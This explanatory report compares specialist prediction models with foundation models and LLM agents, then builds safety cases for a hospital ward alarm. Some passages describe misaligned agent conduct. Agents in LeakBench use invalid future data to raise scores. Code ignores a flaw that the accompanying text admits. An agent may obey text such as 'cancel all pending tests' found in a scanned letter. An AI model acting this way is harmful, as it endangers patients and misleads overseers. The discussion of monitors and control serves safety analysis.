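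In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, Aurora's forecasts of cyclone tracks were 6% more accurate than the official forecasts one day ahead and 20% to 25% more accurate from two to five days ahead. The test did not cover storm strength. For air pollution, CAMS still outperformed Aurora twelve hours ahead in the lower atmosphere, where people breathe.

Fine-tuning the pretrained model improved results over training a new one from scratch by an average of 54% for air pollution and 25% for high-resolution weather. Both tasks have short records, starting in 2017 for CAMS's best air pollution data and 2016 for the high-resolution weather data, so a model trained only on them has little to learn from. Each fine-tuning project took a small team four to eight weeks.

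The existing systems in these tests were mostly physics simulations, so the results don't show that a foundation model beats a specialist model trained on the same data. A later comparison on air pollution favoured the specialist. In *AirMPA*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that takes a weather forecast from another system and predicts only the pollution. It had lower errors than Aurora on all 13 pollutants. Even a plain version with 280 million parameters, about a fifth of Aurora's size, beat Aurora in 32 of 39 comparisons, with errors 7% lower on average. The two models' inputs differed somewhat, so the narrower task may not account for the whole gain. At monitoring stations in China, the United States and Europe, AirMPA was more accurate than Aurora on particles but only about as accurate on ozone.

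Similar errors on extremes appeared in forecasts of an ozone episode in August 2022. Aurora underestimated the peaks over southern China and central North America, and the errors grew at three and five days ahead. AirMPA also underestimated some peaks, even though its final training stage concentrated on high pollution. CAMS captured extreme values better, but its five-day forecast showed high ozone over Greenland that did not occur.

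## General agents that build or use specialist models

Some of the best results in medicine and finance came from combining specialist and general models. Visa caught more cases by combining its own model with a fine-tuned Llama, and an LLM predicted pancreatic cancer best when it supplied the inputs to a small classifier. An organisation can also have a general agent build a specialist model or call one as a tool, so that the general model never computes the prediction itself.

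### Which model computes the prediction

A hospital could use an LLM to estimate each patient's sepsis risk in three ways. It could give the LLM the patient's chart and ask for a number, have the LLM write a program that trains gradient-boosted trees on past admissions, or have the LLM call a sepsis model the hospital already owns. A vendor could describe all three as based on an LLM, but the LLM itself turns the patient's data into a risk only in the first. Rezaee, who reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, calls the other two orchestration and separates the claim that LLMs can orchestrate specialist models from the claim that they can replace them.

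The review sorts systems into eight levels. At levels 1 to 4, the language model computes the answer from text, with increasing help in the prompt. At level 5 it writes code that computes the answer, and at level 6 it chooses or calls a tool. At level 7, a separate network converts an image or graph into numbers, which the language model then receives. Level 8 systems, such as TabPFN, use no language model.

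Rezaee found no evidence that language models can generally replace specialist models. The strongest evidence that they cannot comes from Tan and colleagues, who removed or replaced the pretrained language model in three forecasting systems. Across thirteen datasets, the versions without a language model had smaller errors in most comparisons and needed as little as a thousandth of the computing time. Shuffling the past values barely changed the systems' forecasts, so the systems made little use of their order.

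Tabula-8B is a language model for tables. Its developers reported that it beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points. Other researchers later gave the base model behind Tabula-8B ordinary instruction training with no tables, and it reached 92% of Tabula-8B's accuracy. They also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set.

The review does include successes. Language models led when labels were very scarce, as in Bigan and Dufour's tests, and a model pretrained on 1.1 billion molecules written as text beat graph-based specialists on several chemistry tasks. The results for orchestration are stronger. MLE-STAR, an agent that retrieves existing models and refines them, won medals in 64% of the Kaggle data-science competitions its developers tested it on. Rezaee notes that such scores don't separate the language model's contribution from that of the automated search around it.

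A single author screened the papers. When Rezaee checked the screening rule against an independent rater, the two agreed on 77% of a sample designed to give 50% agreement by chance. About 40% of the works cited are preprints, and only 16% date from 2026, so the review offers little evidence on the newest models. Its strictest test of whether a language model can replace a specialist is also more demanding than most buyers need, because it requires the language model to carry out the same kind of computation as the specialist. A hospital could reasonably accept a model that computes risks differently, if its estimates were as accurate and well calibrated and the hospital had tested it under the shifts it expects.

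### Giving the general model a smaller task

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Foundation Model Collaboration*, compared two uses of the same general model. One of their tasks was to predict a vehicle's path from its recent movement and the layout of the lanes. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2025, to write out the future positions directly. They then fine-tuned it for a smaller supporting task in a system called ProxySelect, which works as follows:

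1. HPNet, a specialist model, generates six possible paths.
2. A program adds four altered paths, for example with a sudden drop in speed or a wrong endpoint.
3. The program draws all ten on a map with the lanes and the vehicle's past path, and numbers them in random order.
4. Qwen returns the number of the path it rates best.

The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions on 10,000 test paths.

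| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Qwen writes the path itself | 5.391 |
| Random choice from the ten paths | 1.520 |
| HPNet alone | 1.339 |
| Hand-written rules choose | 0.980 |
| Qwen chooses, without fine-tuning | 0.974 |
| Qwen chooses, fine-tuned | 0.812 |
| Best of the ten paths every time | 0.594 |

When Qwen predicted the path directly, its error was four times the specialist's, but the combination's error was 39% lower than the specialist's. Choosing a path requires comparing options instead of writing a long list of exact coordinates. The same pattern held for detecting objects in two and three dimensions and for outlining cars in street scenes.

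The general model accounts for only part of the improvement over HPNet. Hand-written rules about curvature and lanes achieved about two-thirds of it, and Qwen did no better than those rules until Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it. The improvement also depended on the picture. When Qwen received the candidates only as text, the error was 1.332, almost the same as HPNet's.

The comparison with direct prediction isn't quite even, because Lin and colleagues prompted Qwen to judge endpoints against a grey reference path in the picture, while the direct version received neither the reference path nor the candidates. They state that the reference path isn't the one the vehicle actually took, but they don't explain where it comes from.

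The smaller task also limits how badly the general model can fail. It can return only one of ten existing paths, and if its reply isn't a valid number, the system can fall back on HPNet's own forecast. But Qwen can still choose one of the badly altered paths, and it can't correct the forecast if all ten are wrong. The tests used recorded traffic, so they don't show what would happen if a car acted on the predictions.

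*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis system that divides the work in a similar way and was used in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. COMPOSER, a specialist model, scores every patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not. For scores in between, Mixtral 8x7B, an open LLM from 2023, searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator then ranks the possible diagnoses. In these cases, the system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the LLM has found a suspected bacterial infection.

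In six weeks of live use covering 754 visits, COMPOSER caught about 71% of sepsis cases, both alone and combined with an LLM that reads clinical notes. Adding the LLM raised the positive predictive value from 25% to 58%. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 16. On earlier data, the LLM alone caught only 34% of cases.

Some of this gain could come from notes in which a doctor had already written that they suspected infection, much as version 1 of Epic's model drew on doctors' orders. But the LLM also raised the positive predictive value from 58% to 81% among patients for whom doctors were already ordering cultures and antibiotics. It must therefore have added more than the doctor's suspicion, although an alert is less useful once treatment has begun.

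COMPOSER's designers decided in advance which model would handle which patients, but an agent with several specialist tools has to make that choice itself for each case. *Picking the Right Specialist* (2026) focuses on this problem in medical agents, whose tools often overlap in what they can do.

### Agents that write the predictor

LLMs can also write the code that trains a specialist model. *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* tested eight LLMs, all older than the current generation, on four tasks from public competitions, including predicting preterm birth from bacterial samples. Only four LLMs completed any task, but the best of the resulting models matched or beat the median human team on all four tasks and beat the winning team on one.

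Competition organisers decide in advance what to predict and which data to use, but a hospital that delegates the whole project leaves these decisions to the agent. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose valid inputs for a model that predicts, at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The available columns included length of stay and procedures, which are not yet known at admission.

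GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash used such columns in all ten of their runs when given no explicit rule about timing, and in none when given one. Claude Fable 5.1, tested in a chat session, avoided them with or without the rule. Among models tested a month earlier, DeepSeek-chat broke the rule in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four.

A simple algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the score made the same mistake. The mistake therefore comes from trying to raise that score and isn't specific to LLMs. On artificial records, the invalid columns raised one model's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.27 to 0.45, so a buyer who saw only the score would have preferred the unusable model. Bao and colleagues found that a program that traces when each input was recorded catches the error, but a filter based on column names does not.

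### Decision dependency

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) examines a problem that checking when inputs were recorded can't reveal. A child-welfare worker who takes a hotline call either screens the case in, which leads to an investigation and possibly to services, or screens it out. The worker needs to know how likely the child is to come to harm if nobody intervenes. But past records show what happened after workers' actual decisions, and services may have prevented some of the harm. This effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes is called decision dependency.

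Let $X$ be what the agency knows about the child, let $T$ be 1 if the worker screened the case in and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be 1 if someone refers the child again within six months. $Y(0)$ is the outcome the child would have without intervention. The worker needs $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$, but a model trained on all the records estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 children shows how much the two can differ.

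| | Several earlier referrals | One earlier referral |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 800 children, 80 referred again (10%) | 100 children, 10 referred again (10%) |
| Screened out | 200 children, 80 referred again (40%) | 900 children, 180 referred again (20%) |
| Recorded rate, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ | 16% | 19% |
| Risk if screened out, $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$ | 40% | 20% |

A model trained on all the records would rank the children with several earlier referrals as safer, although their risk without help is twice as high. A worker who relied on it would screen out the children whom services had helped most. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't expose the error, because its predictions of 16% and 19% would match the outcome rates in those records too.

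The simplest remedy is to train only on the children whom workers screened out:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\,T=0]$$

Zhang and Coston also accept two alternatives. The analyst can train on everyone with the decision as an input and set that input to "screened out" when predicting, or can give more weight to screened-out children of a kind that workers usually screened in. All three methods need the screened-out group to include some children of every kind. They also assume that, among children with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to the child's underlying risk. If workers screened in the cases where the caller sounded most alarmed, and nobody recorded the caller's tone, the 200 screened-out children were probably safer than the other 800, so the 40% would be too low.

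The researchers asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. In healthcare, the target was a patient's cost without a care-management programme, and in employment it was a person's earnings without job training. The prompts ranged from a basic task description to full guidance, which stated the target, the main assumption and the method. The table shows results for the five newest models, which were tested in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

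| Result | Healthcare | Child welfare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance: code matched the target | 2% | 23% | 78% |
| No guidance: text named the problem but code ignored it | 40% | 57% | 14% |
| Practical context only: code matched the target | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full guidance: code matched the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The practical context described how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the prediction. It didn't state the target, but it was enough for the newest models. With the same context, the six older models, tested in August, matched the target in only 51% to 57% of responses, compared with 99% to 100% with full guidance. The newest models therefore seem able to solve the problem but often don't unless the prompt draws attention to it.

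Responses that described the problem in the text but ignored it in the code often included a warning about the omission. In 63 of 86 such child-welfare responses, the text stated that the code didn't estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst could read that warning, but it would be lost in an automated pipeline that ran only the code.

The choice of model also mattered. In child welfare without guidance, Opus 5.5 matched the target in 24 of 30 responses, Fable 5.1 in seven of 30, and the other three models in a combined three of 90. The high rate for employment may come from the models' familiarity with the dataset, which researchers have used for decades to study the effects of interventions. Errors in healthcare may do the least damage on average, even though its 2% rate looks worst, because only 0.9% of the patients were in the programme. They would matter most among the sickest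 patients if those are the patients the programme enrols.

An LLM judge scored the code behind these rates, and nobody ran it. The judge's verdicts on the newest models' code matched an author's in 104 of 105 checked cases. The rates come from single responses, and an agent that could examine the data and revise its work might do better. But human reviewers may not catch everything an agent gets wrong. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent was randomly assigned to favour.

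Another safeguard is to restrict what the agent decides. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), an LLM proposes rules for a short clinical checklist from summary statistics, without access to individual patient records. Statistical tools then accept or reject each rule, and a second agent removes those that make no clinical sense. The result is a fixed checklist that doctors can read. Decision dependency could still affect the checklist, because rules that predict the wrong quantity would do well in a statistical test against recorded outcomes.

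### Measuring an agent's reliability

An agent that builds a predictor may produce a different one on each run, but the hospital can test one version and keep it. If an agent instead chooses tools and interprets their results for each patient, its variability affects every prediction. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variability by giving agents the same task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, then consistency over $T$ tasks is:

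$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Most agents had low consistency, even with randomness in text generation set as low as the models allowed. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

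Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers made tools fail, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions. Most agents stayed accurate when tools failed or formats changed, but many became less accurate after a simple rewording. A fixed XGBoost model gives the same output for the same input, and it has no instructions to reword. An agent that calls XGBoost can give different outputs for the same case, or when its instructions are reworded, if it fills in the inputs differently or picks another tool.

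The study also measured predictability from the agents' own confidence ratings. Recent models' ratings were better calibrated than those of earlier models, but on GAIA's open-ended tasks they were no better at separating successes from failures. A hospital therefore can't yet assume that low confidence ratings will identify the patients for whom an agent chose the wrong tool. The study's other test, on customer service, had only 26 tasks, so the hospital would need to repeat these measurements on its own cases.

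### Distilling a foundation model into trees

Tabular foundation models can also be used to train a fixed predictor. They normally need the labelled training rows at prediction time, so a hospital must keep past patients' records available to the model, and it usually needs a graphics chip as well. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) instead used distillation, in which the foundation model estimates probabilities for the training rows and gradient-boosted trees are trained to reproduce them. The trees then make predictions without the foundation model.

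The teacher must estimate each row's probability without access to that row's label. Otherwise it returns the recorded label with more than 99.9% confidence, even for a borderline case, and the student learns nothing beyond the original label. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and had the teacher predict each part from the other four. The table gives average results on 153 datasets.

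| Model | AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms, graphics chip |
| XGBoost, taught by TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms, ordinary processor |
| CatBoost, trained on the labels | 0.876 | 1.2 ms, ordinary processor |

In Tanna and colleagues' study, the best teacher's AUROC was 0.032 higher than CatBoost's, but the student's was only 0.006 higher, so about four-fifths of the advantage disappeared. They emphasise that the student keeps 96.5% of the teacher's AUROC, but this figure is less useful because random guessing would keep more than half. The student beat CatBoost on 51% of the datasets. Tanna and colleagues describe the CatBoost model as tuned, but they also report doing no tuning for individual datasets. Proper tuning might remove the student's remaining lead.

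Distillation helped mainly on tables with up to 21 columns, where the student's average lead was 0.011, compared with 0.001 on wider ones. It can also hurt performance, as on a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, where the student scored 0.950, the teacher 0.972 and CatBoost 0.978. A developer can anticipate some of these failures by first checking whether the teacher beats ordinary trees on local data.

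The trees' calibration error was within about 0.01 of the teacher's on average, so they may share its faults, such as TabPFN-3's tendency to predict too few defaults. Tanna and colleagues ran each configuration once and didn't test the student models on shifted data. A lender could store and validate the distilled trees like any other specialist model, but would have to test them on later loans itself.

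## Safety cases for narrow tools and for general agents

A hospital needs more than a good test result to know whether it can safely use a model. Someone also has to explain why the result applies to the ward in question and what will happen when the model is wrong. Engineers call this explanation a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the car, aerospace and healthcare industries now use them too.

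*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme with three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm catches at least 75% of patients who deteriorate". Evidence is a result that people can trust, such as the outcome of a trial. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. All three depend on the context, meaning the patients, the staff and the model version.

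A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template on AI and cyberattacks that places evidence directly under a claim. In a safety case for a ward alarm, the missing argument would be a reason to think that next year's patients will resemble those in the trial.

### A ward alarm with a fixed model

Staff on a hypothetical 30-bed general ward want early warning of adults who will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Every morning, a gradient-boosted model computes each patient's risk from vital signs and blood results, and a nurse examines anyone whose risk is above the threshold. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of the patients deteriorate on any given day.

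The hospital starts by listing how the alarm could contribute to harm. It could stay silent for a patient who is getting worse, or raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding. Nurses could also check patients less often because they trust the alarm. To show that these hazards are under control, the hospital needs seven claims.

The first is about use. The model covers adults on this ward, predicts one outcome, and prompts an examination. If doctors start sending patients home because of low scores, the safety case doesn't cover that use, even though the model hasn't changed. The evidence is a written procedure and regular checks of what staff do with the scores.

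The next step is to measure local accuracy with a silent test, which can estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points once about 246 patients have deteriorated. On this ward that takes 12,300 patient-days, or more than a year. If the hospital adds three similar wards, it can finish in about 100 days, but it then has to argue that the wards' patients are similar enough to combine the results.

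Calibration matters because the threshold is a risk and doctors will read it as one. With 500 patients whose predicted risks average 15%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the test would probably reveal a five-point error but not a two-point one.

The claim about alarm load is that nurses can respond in time. The model raises three or four alarms a day, and about one alarm every two days is correct. Whether the ward can manage three or four extra examinations a day depends on its staffing, so a better AUROC on another ward isn't evidence that it can.

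The ward can start checking for distribution shift by counting alarms. It expects about 24 a week, typically varying by about five by chance. A doubling would be noticeable within a week, but a rise of a fifth would take at least a month to detect. Shift monitors can supplement the count, but the hospital also has to compare predictions with outcomes. Outcomes are known after only a day, but they are hard to interpret once the alarm is live, because when nurses respond to an alarm and rescue the patient, the alarm looks false.

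Human fallback means that nurses keep taking vital signs at the usual times whether or not the alarm is working. The hospital can compare how often they do so before and after it introduces the alarm. It can also switch the alarm off in a drill and time how long staff take to notice.

Finally, the model used on the ward has to be the same one that was tested. For a fixed model, this is easy to show with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Any new version has to go through the silent test too.

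Even if all seven claims are true, the alarm will miss about 44 of the ward's roughly 220 deteriorations a year. Safety engineers call this the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named person or organisation has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

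### The same alarm run by an agent

Now suppose the hospital replaces the model with a general agent. The agent reads the whole record, including the notes, decides which patients are in danger, orders blood tests and messages the doctor on call. The hospital can still compare the agent's alarms with outcomes, so much of the evidence applies to both systems, but each claim in the safety case needs an addition.

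| Claim | Evidence that serves both | Extra claim for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | written procedure, checks of what staff do | it takes only permitted actions, whatever the notes contain |
| Local accuracy | silent test on the ward's patients | it decides the same way when someone repeats or rewords the task |
| Calibration | predicted risks against outcomes | its confidence falls when it has misread a note or chosen the wrong tool |
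| Alarm load | alarms and correct alarms per day | staff can also handle its orders and messages |
| Shift detection | alarm counts, later outcomes | staff can detect changes in its tools and in the way doctors write notes |
| Human fallback | drills with the alarm off | someone can stop or reverse a harmful action in time |
| Version changes | new test before each release | the hospital learns of the vendor's updates before patients are affected |

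The extra claim about permitted actions is necessary because an agent can mistake text for an instruction. A gradient-boosted model receives a lactate level as a number and can only use it to compute a risk, but an agent might read a scanned letter that contains the words "cancel all pending tests" and cancel them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists tests that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for this kind of device. They include trying to get it to act outside its role, exposing it to tool failures, and checking that it stops for human approval before an irreversible step.

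A silent test is also less informative for an agent than for the fixed model, whose predictions are the same whether or not anyone sees them. If nobody carries out the agent's order for a blood test, it never receives the results, so the hospital can't learn what it would have done next. The hospital needs simulated patients, or a period in which a doctor approves every order.

Such approval may protect patients less than it seems to. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper mainly about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that people can oversee a narrow tool because they add something it lacks. A nurse who responds to an alarm, for example, examines the patient. But if an agent writes that the notes contain no sign of infection, a nurse can confirm this only by reading the notes, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. This problem is smaller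 for a single order than for a summary, because a doctor can often judge whether a lactate test is reasonable without repeating the whole analysis.

Version changes are harder to control because the model usually belongs to someone else. Lee and colleagues note that vendors may update a model without telling its users. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, has proposed running a fixed test every night to catch such changes. A test with 200 saved cases has a 13% chance of missing an update that alters one decision in 100, and an 82% chance of missing one that alters one in 1,000. Running the same cases again the next night would hardly help. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so some decisions will change without any update.

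The extra claims also make it harder to be confident in the case as a whole. If a hospital is 95% sure of each of seven claims, and its doubts are independent, it is only 70% sure that all seven are true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for a seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. For the agent's fourteen claims, the figure is 99.6%, so the hospital can tolerate only half as much doubt about each. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach, and they doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities precisely. Still, the calculation shows why adding abilities to a system weakens its safety case unless the evidence grows too.

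### How many clean cases a low failure rate takes

Every alarm misses some patients, so the hospital estimates the alarm's sensitivity with an ordinary confidence interval. Other failures, such as an order for a dangerous drug in the wrong patient's record, should almost never happen. A hospital will usually have seen none of these and has to work out what that shows about how often they occur.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

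$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The hospital needs about 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one of $n$ tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim requires about 47,000 tests.

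A system that only just meets the target will rarely pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of passing, the system therefore has to be roughly ten times safer than the hospital wants to claim.

The agent on the 30-bed ward reviews 30 patients a day, so 30,000 reviews take 1,000 days. Fifty similar wards could complete them in 20 days. Speed matters because all the reviews must test the same version of the model, and an update partway through leaves the hospital with two smaller tests of different models.

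The tests must also be independent. If patients stay for five days on average, 30,000 daily reviews cover only 6,000 patients. In the worst case, a failure on one day of a patient's stay recurs on every other day, so the bound is 3 in 6,000, or 1 in 2,000. Reviewers must also recognise the failures. If they notice only half, a clean record bounds the true failure rate at $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

### When the tasks are open-ended

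The bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet in use. For the fixed alarm, those cases are the patients on the ward, and a silent test covers all of them. The agent's cases also depend on what staff ask it to do, which may change as they learn what it can do.

Let $w_k$ be the share of task type $k$ in actual use, $p_k$ the agent's failure rate on it, and $n_k$ the number of clean tests. Then:

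$$p_{\text{use}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k,\qquad p_k\lesssim\frac{3}{n_k}$$

Suppose the hospital has run 30,000 tests without a failure, of which 300 involve changing a patient's medication. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 overall, but 1 in 100 for medication changes. If doctors begin to use the agent mainly for medication, the overall figure no longer applies. A task type missing from the tests is a bigger problem. If it makes up just 1% of use and the agent always fails at it, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the claimed limit.

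It can also be hard to decide what counts as a failure. A prediction that a patient will go to intensive care can be checked against what happened, but people can disagree about whether a summary of the notes left out something important. Relins and Birks argue that open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written programs that passed their automatic tests were often still unfit for use.

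Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering an approach that resembles the licensing of doctors, in which examiners test a sample of skills and supervised practice follows. The comparison is reasonable for supervised practice, which exposes the agent to real conditions. It is weaker for exams, because examiners know from long experience how people's exam results relate to their work. Models can combine abilities in ways people don't, so that experience may not apply to them. For example, several models from the leaderboard of a medical licensing test did poorly at predicting outcomes for patients at NYU Langone.

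The hospital can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the agent is able to do. A separate program could let it send an alert or order one of five blood tests, and reject everything else. The agent's inputs would still be open-ended, but it would have only six possible actions, and the hospital could count error-free test cases for each. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends also proving mathematically that such a program works, since a proof covers all inputs and doesn't need 30,000 cases. But even a program that works perfectly can't check whether the agent ordered the right blood test or failed to send an alert when it should have.

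Innolitics describes UpDoc, a medical device cleared in December 2025 in which an LLM talks with the patient and a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

### Where frontier safety cases depart from older practice

Developers of the most capable general models face the most extreme form of the open-ended problem. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published safety case sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think this work uses their field's term without enough of its method.

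Their main objection is that many of these safety cases begin only once the model is finished. The developer then tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found none. The main reason to trust an aircraft is that engineers looked for hazards from the start and changed the design to remove or reduce them. This work continues until the last aircraft is retired. Aircraft makers also run tests, such as checking how an engine withstands a bird strike, but these are not the main grounds for trust.

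The mathematics of testing supports this objection. If a safety case relies only on tests of the finished system, $n$ tests without a failure can't justify claiming a failure rate much below $3/n$, and nobody can run enough tests to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Evidence about how developers built the system gives a separate reason for confidence. For instance, the hospital knows that the ward alarm's model can't cancel a blood test because nobody gave it any way to do so.

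Feakins and colleagues also object to how frontier developers define hazards. One influential framework covers only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It isn't clear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard before the damage reaches that threshold. A hospital can't use a safety case based on this definition, because the harms it worries about affect one patient at a time.

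It is less clear how much of the older method can transfer. Lee and colleagues stress that nobody specifies a large model's behaviour line by line, and that developers discover many of its abilities only after training. Feakins and colleagues accept that some quantitative techniques will struggle with such systems, but they see no reason to stop listing hazards, reducing them and recording who accepts the hazards that remain. This seems right for developers. A hospital that rents access to a model is in a weaker position because it had no part in the model's design and usually can't see how the vendor trained it.

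### The arguments for preferring narrow tools

Relins and Birks propose a rule of "technological parsimony", under which an organisation should prefer a narrow tool if the tool can address the problem and the organisation has the data, methods and expertise to build it. Otherwise, the organisation should record why it needs a general model. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI, by which they mean systems built on LLMs, until researchers have evaluated it on specific police tasks.

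One argument for narrow tools is that building them produces much of the evidence for their safety case. To train a model that predicts reoffending, a developer has to define reoffending, collect labelled cases and measure the errors, and can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. With an LLM, a police force can have a system running as soon as someone has written a prompt, without having to define success or measure anything. Narrow tools are also expensive to build, so there are few enough for auditors to examine.

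The argument is strong for agents and for models that write analyses, but weaker for predictions. When Kuo and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 for the risk of death after a brain haemorrhage, it returned a number that they could check against whether patients died, exactly as they did for XGBoost. Relins and Birks would still treat that system as general, because they classify a system by the model inside it, not by how the system is presented. Their rule is a useful reminder that an LLM's errors can spread through a larger system, but it puts a probability that anyone can check in the same category as a five-page intelligence report. It also doesn't address tabular and time-series foundation models, which are trained broadly but return only numbers.

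*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) focuses more on control than on measurement. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but narrow. The Go program AlphaGo is highly capable at one game, and a small language model is general but not very capable. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties need more care. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, because he believes nobody could control them.

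Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that tools are safe. The argument gives a hospital little reason to choose XGBoost over an LLM that only returns a risk, because neither can act. It gives the hospital more reason to hesitate before letting the LLM place orders. But a ward agent that can only send an alert or order one of five blood tests is far from the systems Aguirre fears most, so the hospital's decision should depend mainly on ordinary evidence about errors.

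Yoshua Bengio and colleagues separate generality from agency more sharply in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would cover many fields but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would weigh those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how much the theories disagree. People could also use the system to supervise an agent. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

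If Bengio and colleagues are right, a general model can answer questions without acting, which gives a third option besides a narrow tool and a general agent. Many of the general models in the medical and financial comparisons already worked this way. But the proposal was an untested research plan. The model's probabilities would still need checking against outcomes, which for rare harms again takes tens of thousands of cases. A short program could also turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking it which medical order would most improve a patient's chances and then placing that order.

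### Objections to the preference

Narrow tools also fail. The first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice. Researchers could measure the sepsis model's failure because it had one task and a numerical output, but many hospitals were already using the model by the time the study appeared. A narrow design makes a good test possible but does not ensure that anyone runs it. The model's results also varied widely across hospitals, which suggests that findings about a narrow tool do not necessarily carry over from one organisation to the next. The ward in the example would need its own silent test whatever other hospitals had found.

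A preference for narrow tools can also lead to avoidable deaths or financial losses if the general model is more accurate. Suppose the agent catches 90% of deteriorating patients and the narrow tool catches 80%. Over 10,000 patient-days with 200 deteriorations, the agent catches 20 more. If early treatment saves one in ten of those patients, the agent saves two lives. It is worth using only if its own mistakes cause fewer than two deaths per 10,000 patient-days, or one in 5,000. By the $3/n$ rule, the hospital needs 15,000 patient-days without a fatal mistake to show this. If the agent saved 20 lives instead of two, 1,500 patient-days would be enough.

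The size of the benefit therefore determines how much safety evidence the hospital needs. The parsimony rule leaves this out, because it depends only on whether a narrow tool can address the problem, not on how much worse the tool would be. Aguirre accepts that avoiding general agents has a "real cost", such as slower medical progress, but argues that humanity can wait because almost everyone will still benefit later. This is a serious argument when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, but it is less convincing for a ward alarm, because the patients who die in the meantime won't benefit later and the hospital can switch a bad agent off.

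Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) raises a different problem, which is that people may turn tools into agents. A system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so companies that use agents will tend to outcompete those that don't. Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to examine and which calculations or experiments to run instead of learning only from what people give it.

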